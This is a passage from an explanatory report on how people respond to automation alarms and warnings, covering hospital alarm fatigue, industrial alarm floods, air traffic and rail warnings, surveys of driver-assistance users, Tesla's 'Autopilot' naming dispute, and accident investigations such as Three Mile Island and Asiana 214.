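Nurses, plant operators, air traffic controllers and train drivers work with alarms for years, whereas the volunteers in the Tesla study did so for a month. Much of the equipment these workers use also logs each alarm and the response to it. The logs come from real work, but they usually don't show whether someone had already noticed the problem.

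### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm fatigue is the hospital term for a kind of habituation in which staff who hear too many unimportant alarms respond late or not at all. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

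Nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the stored heart tracings and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the tracings, accounted for 45.2% of all the alarms. At least 79% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rhythm, excluding those from a patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Guidelines don't recommend drug treatment for episodes shorter than 30 seconds, and only 12 lasted that long. But all 12 were life-threatening, so staff can't ignore this alarm.

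Some of the excess alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of about 130 to 135, and the alarm limit was set at 130. That patient's monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms about patients' conditions were correct, but only 12.9% were correct and also required action. On a general ward, 38.9% were correct and 1.0% also required action. Even if better sensors had removed every incorrect alarm in intensive care, 83% of the remaining alarms would have required no action.

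In one study, when no clinician was in the room, nurses took a median of 3.3 minutes to check on a child after an alarm in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. They took longer if, in the previous two hours, the child had set off more alarms that needed no action. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but nurses may also have sensibly judged that a child with 80 harmless alarms was probably having another. The study was too small to adjust for nurses' workload.

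The same team later filmed 38 nurses for 551 hours. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms called for action, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded faster if they were early in their shifts, had less than a year's experience or had only one patient. New nurses may not yet have learned how rarely alarms matter. Tiredness and workload could explain the other two findings at least as well as alarm fatigue could.

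Average response times across all alarms can hide how staff set priorities. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed two months of logs from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132. By the study's estimates, an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median for severe alarms and about 21 seconds to the median for less severe ones. Staff therefore seem to keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms even when there are more alarms overall. However, confirming an alarm only means acknowledging it on the monitor, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were true.

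### Removing and re-tuning alarms

Simple changes to alarm settings can remove most alarms. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* describes an analysis of more than 150,000 hours of data from general wards. Lowering the blood-oxygen limit from 88% to 80% would have removed 88% of the alarms, and a 15-second delay would have removed 71% of the rest, leaving about 3.5%. But reanalysing old data can't show whether a nurse who hears the alarm at 80% would arrive too late.

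Studies on working wards have had mixed results. In an American study cited in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), adjusting alarm limits for heart rate and breathing by 15% cut unnecessary alarms by 43%, reportedly without compromising safety. In the study reported in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (2016), Sowan, Gomez and colleagues changed an intensive care unit's default settings and trained its nurses, but this was not enough to improve alarm fatigue.

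Training alone may have a modest effect. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* counts a response as effective if a nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. After the hospital introduced a manual, the share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.93%. More than half of the alarms still got a late response or were only silenced.

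*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and concluded that the effects of alarm management on safety remain uncertain. Better evidence would require very large trials. In the San Francisco study, 7.6% of patients died in hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative fall in that rate, a trial would need roughly 18,000 patients in each of two groups. The study's five units would take more than six years to treat that many, and a trial that assigned whole units to different settings would need even more patients.

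Software that combines several measurements might give fewer and better alarms. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* (2025) used a computed safety index to follow 1,529 ward patients. The index was at alarm level for 0.5% of monitored minutes, or about six minutes per patient per day.

*Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) divides each patient's stay into eight-hour blocks and counts a block as one alarm if the risk score reaches the threshold at any point. A bed can therefore have only about three alarms a day, however often a real device would sound, so its alarm counts are not comparable with the 187 audible alarms in San Francisco. The study also used existing records, so it could not measure how nurses would respond.

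### Prescribing alerts

Prescribing software checks each order for problems such as allergies and drug interactions, and interrupts the doctor if it finds one. Doctors can usually override the alert and continue. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also miss the true ones.

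A high override rate does not prove that doctors ignore alerts. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 59.6% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, which is a reasonable response to a high reading.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) gives stronger evidence that doctors distinguish between alerts rather than overriding them by reflex. The alerts warned that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of them when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but only 4% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned, perhaps wrongly, that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would do so again.

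The response an alert demands also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) compares three levels of alert at a specialist hospital:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.91% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 0.99% |

About one reminder in 100 intercepted a prescription. Drivers in the test-track studies also complied more when ignoring an alert had consequences. But the hospital did not assign the levels at random. It used reminders mainly for low-risk problems, which doctors had less reason to correct. A high interception rate also shows only that the alert changed the prescription, not that the change helped the patient.

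### Alarm floods in process plants

When a pump fails in a chemical plant, the flow drops, the pressure changes and a vessel may overheat, and each can set off its own alarm. This can cause an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood, which ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. At ten alarms in ten minutes, an operator who spends a minute on each has no time for anything else.

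The main guides to preventing this are the American standard ISA-18.2 and *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191, from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. EEMUA recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives 12 an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. Emerson, which sells control systems, acknowledges that the targets are based largely on the experience of companies on the committees that wrote the guides.

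That experience has some value, but it doesn't show that operators make fewer mistakes at one alarm per ten minutes than at three. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) surveyed 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. About a third met EEMUA's recommendation, and roughly another quarter had one to two alarms per ten minutes. The survey is good evidence that plants can meet the target, but it did not test whether meeting it prevents accidents.

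Alarms can also come in floods that an average doesn't show. A console with 140 alarms in a day meets the target even if 100 of them arrive in the ten minutes after a compressor fails, when the operator most needs help. A plant could therefore remove hundreds of routine alarms and still leave its operators overwhelmed in an emergency.

Operators could work through a flood of alarms more easily if few had high priority. ISA-18.2 suggests about 5%, but a student thesis by Hills found that high-priority alarms at two companies were five to six times as common as the standards recommend. If more than a quarter of alarms are marked urgent, the label does little to help operators decide what to do first.

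Cutting alarms can also make operators less aware of what is happening in the plant. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may require a tenfold reduction in alarms, and that companies struggle to do this without weakening that awareness. An alarm that needs no action may still help an operator follow the process, though a status display could show the same information.

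### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alerts lead people to ignore true ones or respond to them late. The study analysed aircraft tracks around 495 real-world alerts, of which 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58%.

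Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came. A conference version of the analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered five facilities and found that higher false-alert rates were not associated with more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

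Earlier work for the US aviation regulator found a similar pattern. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) reported that controllers did not respond to most alerts, and that when they did act, they usually did so before the alert. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at en route centres were a nuisance. That is more than the 45% that Wickens and colleagues classed as false, probably because an alert about a real conflict is still a nuisance to a controller who has already solved it.

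In the laboratory, by contrast, Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots complied less as false alerts increased. One likely reason for the difference is that controllers watch the aircraft as their main job, so the alert is a second check on something they can already see, while the students also had to attend to a tracking task. Controllers also have far more at stake than students in an experiment, and their years of training may help them recognise common kinds of false alert, such as one for an aircraft that is about to level off as instructed.

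When a conflict between two flight paths was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. They may have waited for the alert and then needed time to check it. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes to the system, except perhaps to help controllers with these conflicts.

Their result may not hold where almost every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African airspace, and experts judged 313 of them false. The full paper warns that controllers may also start to ignore other alarms that have the same sound.

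### Warnings that train drivers must acknowledge

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a bell in the cab when the signal ahead is green and a horn when it is yellow or red. According to the *AWS & TPWS Handbook* (2015), the train makes an emergency stop if the driver doesn't acknowledge the horn by pressing a button within two to three seconds. Pressing the button cancels the braking and turns a disc on the desk yellow and black to remind the driver that they have acknowledged a warning.

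The Automatic Warning System (AWS) protects a driver who does not respond to a warning, but not one who presses the button out of habit and carries on. McLeod, Walker and Mills surveyed 277 drivers for *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, and 155 (56%) said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once, though most of these said it had happened only a few times. The true number could be higher, because drivers may not notice or remember what they do automatically.

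McLeod and colleagues also looked at a sample of train recordings. In seven of 11 cases, the driver was already pressing the button before the horn sounded, probably after seeing the AWS magnet on the track. In the other four, the driver took an average of 0.60 seconds to respond. The sample is too small to show how common such anticipation is. Pressing the button early only prevents the brakes from coming on, whereas the air traffic controllers who acted early solved the problem by moving an aircraft.

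In British incident data from 1996 to 2002, the most common cause of passing a red signal was failing to respond to an earlier caution signal. McLeod and colleagues say that in these cases the driver cancelled the warning correctly but did not brake as needed. They treat this as a mode error because the same horn sounds for yellow signals, red signals, speed restrictions and certain level crossings. The disc display in the cab doesn't show which one triggered it. They recommend making each warning's meaning clear and removing warnings that need no action.

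A second British system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), can brake a train that passes a red signal. McLeod and colleagues describe a scenario in which a driver does not notice the TPWS light, assumes that AWS caused the braking, resets the system and drives on past the signal. *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research (T725)*, from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, describes research that developed control panels to help drivers work out why the train had braked.

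Vigilance devices check whether the driver is responsive. Typically, if the driver has not used the controls for a set time, a light or buzzer comes on, and the train brakes unless the driver presses a button or pedal. This can stop a train whose driver has collapsed. But the press, like the nudge that ended Autopilot's reminders, does not show that the driver is watching the line ahead. The evidence from AWS suggests that drivers could come to respond automatically, although AWS warnings, unlike vigilance checks, are tied to places on the track. CaRRL's *In Cab Warning Systems* (2021), a Canadian report, finds that drivers' ability to handle alarms varies with their experience, route knowledge and mental state, and with whether they expected the situation.

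### Who sets the threshold and who pays

The people who choose an alarm's threshold often don't have to listen to it. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that manufacturers of patient monitors deliberately accept many false alarms. A missed cardiac arrest could lead to a lawsuit, while another false alarm costs the manufacturer almost nothing. False alarms take up nurses' time and disturb patients' sleep. Staff in the Swedish emergency departments said that the beeping was especially hard on patients with dementia.

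Hospitals can add unnecessary alarms through their own settings and rules. One hospital in San Francisco had changed the alert for a slow ventricular rhythm from the manufacturer's default, a silent text message, to an audible warning. The rhythm needs no treatment, yet the monitors sounded 4,361 warnings for it in a month, and 94.8% of those were false. Nurses may also lack the authority to change an alarm limit. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that most Israeli hospitals have reserved this decision for physicians.

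A plant's owner has more reason to balance the risk of unnecessary shutdowns against the risk of accidents, because it pays for both. In air traffic control and on the railways, the organisation that runs the system largely decides when warnings occur, while controllers and drivers deal with the interruptions. A controller may only need to glance at the radar screen after a false conflict alert, but a driver must respond to every AWS warning or the train will stop.

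None of these sectors has strong evidence that fewer alarms led to fewer deaths or accidents. Hospitals have the best evidence that fewer alarms reduced noise, which benefits patients and staff. Fewer false alarms are more likely to improve safety where operators rely mainly on the alarm for information, as a nurse outside the patient's room does, than where they are already watching, as a controller watches aircraft.

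## Surveys of what users believe and how names mislead them

Researchers have to ask operators what they think a system can do and why they put up with its alerts, because cameras and alarm logs record only what operators do. Most of the evidence below concerns cars and comes from IIHS and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity funded by American motoring clubs.

### What regular users do while the car steers

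Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023) surveyed 604 American owners by phone and online in 2021 for *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*. All regularly used Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 1.0 or Tesla's Autopilot, in cars from model years 2015 to 2021. Only Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Owners rated how often they did various things with the system on and with it off. The table gives the share who did each at least sometimes.

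| Activity | Super Cruise, on / off | ProPILOT Assist, on / off | Autopilot, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 65% / 30% | 43% / 34% | 46% / 31% |
| Texting | 49% / 14% | 19% / 10% | 44% / 18% |
| Both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds | 44% / 5% | 15% / 8% | 40% / 14% |
| Looking away from the road for more than a few seconds | 54% / 12% | 22% / 10% | 44% / 19% |

The gap was widest for Super Cruise, even though it monitors drivers with a camera. Super Cruise works only on mapped, divided highways, so its owners were comparing highway driving with all their other driving, including in towns, which may explain part of the gap.

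With Super Cruise on, 76% of its users said it was safe to look away for more than a few seconds, compared with 9% when driving unassisted. 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road, mostly in free-flowing motorway traffic. They were treating a Level 2 car as if it were Level 3, even though they could not count on a takeover request.

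The differences between systems may reflect their owners as much as their designs. A quarter of the Autopilot users were under 35, compared with 4% of the Super Cruise users.

### Reminders and lockouts

Most owners had received an attention reminder, and most of those had been doing something else at the time. Mueller and colleagues asked these owners whether the reminders had changed their habits. About a third of Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist users said they now did other things less often while driving, but only 7% of Super Cruise users did. Between 10% and 19% of each system's users said they did so more often. A few owners admitted to fooling the monitoring, for example by strapping a water bottle to the wheel.

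Reminders were still popular. Only about a fifth of the people who had received one were even somewhat annoyed, and 56% to 57% of all owners called reminders extremely helpful. But the question about helpfulness referred to getting "drivers" to pay attention, so owners may have had other drivers in mind.

Lockouts annoyed more people. About four in ten Super Cruise and Autopilot users said they had experienced one, and 54% of those were at least somewhat annoyed. Of all Autopilot users, 43% called lockouts extremely helpful, compared with 32% of those who had experienced one.

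### Subaru owners and alerts that seem false

Subaru's DriverFocus uses a camera to watch for distraction and drowsiness, even when the driver is doing all the driving. If the driver seems distracted, it beeps three times and displays "keep eyes on road". *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) surveyed 3,475 American owners of cars from model years 2019 to 2023. Of these, 87% said they had DriverFocus on every time or most times they drove, and 70% wanted it in their next car. The 70% figure is better evidence of acceptance, because DriverFocus usually comes on whenever the car starts and owners have to turn it off.

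Among drivers who had received a distraction alert, 43% felt that they had not been distracted most or all of the times they were alerted. Many of those alerts were probably correct. Of the drivers who reported false alerts, 37% said they had been adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls. Another common answer was changing lanes, but DriverFocus suppresses distraction alerts while the turn signal is on, so many of these drivers had probably not signalled. Other alerts seem to have been false, such as those that came when drivers shifted in their seats or scratched their faces.

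| Opinion | Use it most or every time | Use it sometimes or less |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts come too soon | 26% | 51% |
| Alerts are annoying | 41% | 67% |
| Want it in next car | 75% | 39% |

Among owners with a driver profile, only 4% had turned DriverFocus off in it. The most common reasons were too many alerts (41%) and annoyance (40%). Cox and colleagues point out that people who get many alerts would probably benefit most. But the survey did not compare how many false alerts regular and irregular users received, so it can't show that false alerts made people use the system less. Someone who dislikes being monitored may also be quicker to call an alert false.

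The sample probably makes DriverFocus look more acceptable than it is. Subaru helped design the survey and emailed invitations to 200,000 owners, only 1.7% of whom completed it. More than two-thirds of respondents were over 60, an age group that tends to be less distracted while driving and so should get fewer alerts.

IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) suggests starting with a vibration and adding sound only after repeated signs of distraction or clear danger. Explaining to buyers which behaviours trigger an alert might also reduce annoyance, since some of it seems to come from justified alerts.

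### Shared steering

In its 2024 survey, IIHS questioned 1,260 regular users of systems that allow shared steering (Ford and Nissan) and systems that don't (General Motors and Tesla). Most owners in both groups believed that their system kept helping when they steered within the lane. Owners who are wrong about this risk mode confusion, especially in a Tesla, whose lane centring stays off until the driver turns it back on. The General Motors system can resume by itself, but only once the driver has returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes with a delay.

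The owners also watched videos filmed from the driver's seat with the automation on. In one, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer whose tyres touched the lane line. Owners with shared steering were 40% less likely than the rest to say they would drive hands-free in that situation. In another, where the pickup had been weaving, they were 48% less likely. These are relative differences, so "40% less likely" could mean 30% of owners instead of 50%, or 6% instead of 10%.

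Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers become reluctant to steer if they have to keep turning the system back on. This could affect their habits even if they misunderstand how the system works. On an empty road, both groups gave similar answers about their hands, which counts against the idea that owners with shared steering are more cautious in general.

But people chose their own cars, and each group contained only two manufacturers' systems. Ford and Nissan owners may differ from General Motors and Tesla owners in age, experience or reaction to danger, and their cars also have different displays and reminders. The survey therefore does not prove that shared steering caused the difference. To test that, researchers could lend people identical cars and randomly assign whether lane centring stays on when they steer.

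### How far to trust the answers

People forget what they do at the wheel, and some won't admit it. In the survey of regular users, 6% of Autopilot owners said they slept at least sometimes while driving with the system off. Some may have meant nodding off for a moment, but others probably answered carelessly. A few careless answers could explain much of a figure as small as 6%, but not the difference between 54% and 12% of Super Cruise users looking away from the road.

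How survey questions are worded also affects the answers. Autopilot users in particular were more likely to report doing some risky things more often with the system on when Mueller and colleagues asked them directly than when they rated each situation separately. Twenty respondents seem to have counted any switch-off as a lockout, including some caused by bad weather or their own steering.

The survey also left out owners who had stopped using their systems, perhaps because they didn't trust them. The filmed studies support the general finding that experienced users do other things more often when the car steers, but the survey's exact percentages are much less reliable.

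### What a name suggests

Drivers form opinions about automation before they own it. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports annual surveys of about 2,000 people, who rated how much they would trust each level of automation to make a crash less likely. Trust in Level 2 rose over the period. In 2025, 44% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about over-reliance on Level 2, while 25% were that concerned about confusion over how to use it. Respondents had all just watched a video explaining the levels, so they may have been better informed than most buyers.

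A buyer may see only a system's name. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 phone survey of 2,005 American drivers, each asked about two of five Level 2 system names chosen at random. The drivers heard the names without the brands or any description, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist". "Autopilot" also had the highest share for every other behaviour in the survey, including napping, which 6% considered acceptable, compared with 3% for the other names.

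Because the names were assigned at random, this is good evidence that a name affects what people believe when they know little else about the system. But some participants may have recognised "Autopilot" from news coverage, and so reacted to Tesla's reputation as well as the word. The result also doesn't show what owners believe after months of driving. In the survey of regular users, Super Cruise owners were more comfortable than Autopilot owners with not watching the road, even though the name "Super Cruise" suggests less automation.

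### How an introduction changes behaviour

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested whether a name and introduction also affect driving. They randomly assigned 90 people who had never driven a Level 2 car to learn about "DriveAssist" or "AutonoDrive". Both names referred to Super Cruise in a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with the branding covered.

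The DriveAssist and AutonoDrive materials contained the same basic safety information, but the first emphasised the system's limits and the second emphasised what it could do. The DriveAssist video showed the driver's hands resting near the wheel. The AutonoDrive video showed the driver smiling with her hands behind her head, while the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. Participants learned about the system from a booklet, a video or a demonstration on the road, then drove about 31 miles with a researcher beside them.

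Nearly everyone understood that they had to pay attention throughout. But according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the study, the AutonoDrive group were more likely to believe that the car would respond to a construction worker standing in the road, although the materials stated that it would not. They also kept their hands and feet away from the wheel and pedals for longer. When the system switched off without warning, they were more likely to take at least 5 seconds to respond.

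Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew. An uneventful drive gives people no reason to doubt that the car would stop for a worker. The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the name, because the pictures, wording and tone also changed.

Participants rated the demonstration more useful than the booklet or video, but those who had seen it were the least likely to respond promptly to the switch-off. Watching a researcher drive without trouble may have reassured them too much.

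Instruction can help people read a display. In another study described by IIHS, 80 people watched videos of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class whose steering-wheel icon turned from green to grey when lane centring became inactive. Most people without training struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive. Many who had received a short introduction to the icons could tell, but they often didn't know why it was inactive.

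Drivers may forget what they have learned, however. Singer and Jenness cite a two-month study by Matthias Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers tended to forget limitations of adaptive cruise control that they had learned about but never experienced. Owners may therefore need reminders of rare but dangerous limitations long after buying the car.

Getting owners to take any training is another problem. Owners in focus groups for *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) said they learned mainly by trial and error. The researchers then offered optional training to people driving a 2023 Ford Mustang Mach-E. More than 80% of those offered short interactive lessons during the drive completed most or all of them. The researchers had chosen a quiet route and safe places for each lesson to start, and they did not test whether the lessons made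 anyone drive more safely.

### Tesla's names in California

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla had broken state law by using "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing. The case also concerned a claim on Tesla's website, cited in California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV gave Tesla 60 days to act on its use of "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state.

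California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla complied and had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing by 17 February. The company had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

But Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV had never proved that consumers were confused (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). It had earlier argued that the DMV implicitly approved the names by knowing about them for years without acting, and that the case violated its right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). Teoh's survey is partial evidence against the argument about confusion, since the name "Autopilot" made more people think that unsafe behaviour was safe. But those people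 had not seen Tesla's website or manual, so the survey does not show how many buyers were misled. The court does not appear to have ruled on Tesla's suit as of early December 2026.

In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in a separate case that California customers could not sue Tesla as a class over its self-driving claims. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* attributes the ruling to a lack of proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The ruling does not settle whether the names are misleading.

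It will be hard to measure whether dropping the name "Autopilot" makes drivers more careful. Tesla also removed Autosteer, its automated steering feature, from the driver assistance included with new cars, according to InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot*. The systems in cars sold before and after the change therefore differ in function as well as name, and existing owners already know theirs as Autopilot.

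## Accident investigations in aviation, shipping and industrial plants

Accident investigators use recorders, wreckage and interviews to find out what the automation was doing, what information and alarms it gave, and what the operators believed. In the accidents below, a message was missing, false or too weak to notice, or so many came at once that operators could not sort them. Most involved several of these faults.

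### A light that showed a command

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened automatically, as designed. When the pressure fell again, the control system cut the power that held the valve open, and a light on the control panel went out. The operators took the dark light to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve had power. The valve had stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

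The operators also had no instrument that directly measured how much water covered the reactor core. They judged it from the level in a connected tank, which was rising because steam elsewhere was pushing water into it. They had been trained never to let that tank fill, so they cut back the emergency water that the plant had automatically started pumping in. About half the core melted. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

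The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It attributed those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. In an earlier incident, in 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at only 9% power, and the reactor was not damaged. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear regulator required plants to show the actual position of these valves.

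### A chirp in the chart room

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, with its autopilot using GPS to follow a programmed route. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes later. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading, and the autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current. About 33 hours later the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt.

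The receiver signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display three inches high. But it stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officers kept watch, and they probably never heard the chirps. The receiver could have triggered a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

Two other alarms might have alerted the officers to the error. The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own estimate and sounded an alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed no matter how far the ship drifted. The depth alarm normally sounded when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. If it had been set to 3 metres, it might have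 warned the officers as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not check for that mark because its designers had expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or an unchanging position. The map on the officers' console therefore kept showing the ship on its route.

Earlier losses of signal had usually made the map jump and set off the position alarm. This time the map was steady and the alarm silent, so the officers had some reason to think the position was good, but they were relying on an alarm that could not detect this fault. Every hour they also read the ship's coordinates off the GPS display and plotted them on a chart, apparently without noticing the letters on the same screen, although they knew what the letters meant. Bainbridge had described the same weakness in plant operators' logs.

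The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the causes. It also named the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. The second officer told the captain he had seen a buoy when he had not, and did nothing when lookouts reported unexpected red lights and then blue and white water ahead. A continuous alarm would have revealed the fault shortly after departure. The officers would also have found it long before the grounding if they had checked the ship's position against its other position receiver, which used radio signals from land.

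### An autopilot that pushed back

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, under manual control when the crew accidentally activated the go-around switches, which command the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. According to *Automation in Aviation*, a review of accidents (Gawron, 2019), the extra thrust took the aircraft above its approach path, and the crew pushed the nose down to get back to it. They then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode and trimmed the nose up against their nose-down inputs. An automatic protection against stalling later activated, and the crew tried to climb away. With the trim far out of position and the engines at high thrust, the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

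The crew seem to have known the mode, since the captain told the first officer on the cockpit recording that he had triggered the go-around. But they seem not to have understood that the autopilot was moving the tailplane against them, or that pushing on the control column would not disconnect it in that mode. Japan's accident investigators listed many causes, including the lack of a direct warning about the trim, the crew's handling and their understanding of the system. Airbus had already offered a modification that would let pilots disconnect the autopilot by pushing on the column, but the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

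Three years earlier, the autopilot of an Airbus A310 at Moscow had also trimmed the nose up during a go-around while the pilot pushed it down. That crew regained control after several extreme swings in pitch. An alarm for conflicting inputs would have helped both crews understand the problem, but pilots who can override the autopilot with a firm push do not need to understand it within a few seconds.

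### Speed control that had stopped

Asiana Airlines flight 214 was too high as it approached San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how the pilot flying the Boeing 777 chose an autopilot mode to descend faster. The aircraft began to climb instead, because the altitude set in the autopilot was above it. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

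At 500 feet, the aircraft was at the correct speed of 137 knots, so a single glance at the number would have been reassuring, but the speed was falling quickly. The engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the 700 it needed. At that rate, it would descend the remaining 500 feet in 25 seconds. The crew realized at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet. The aircraft struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

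The cockpit displayed the word HOLD. But according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the approach, the pilot flying did not call out his mode selection, and his colleague was about to set the flaps at that moment. AINonline's *Asiana 214* reports another way the crew might have recovered speed control without noticing they had lost it. Turning off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same time would have reset the automatic throttle. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of doing this on visual approaches, but this crew never had both off at once. If the habit usually restored speed control, it may also have kept pilots on earlier flights from noticing the HOLD mode.

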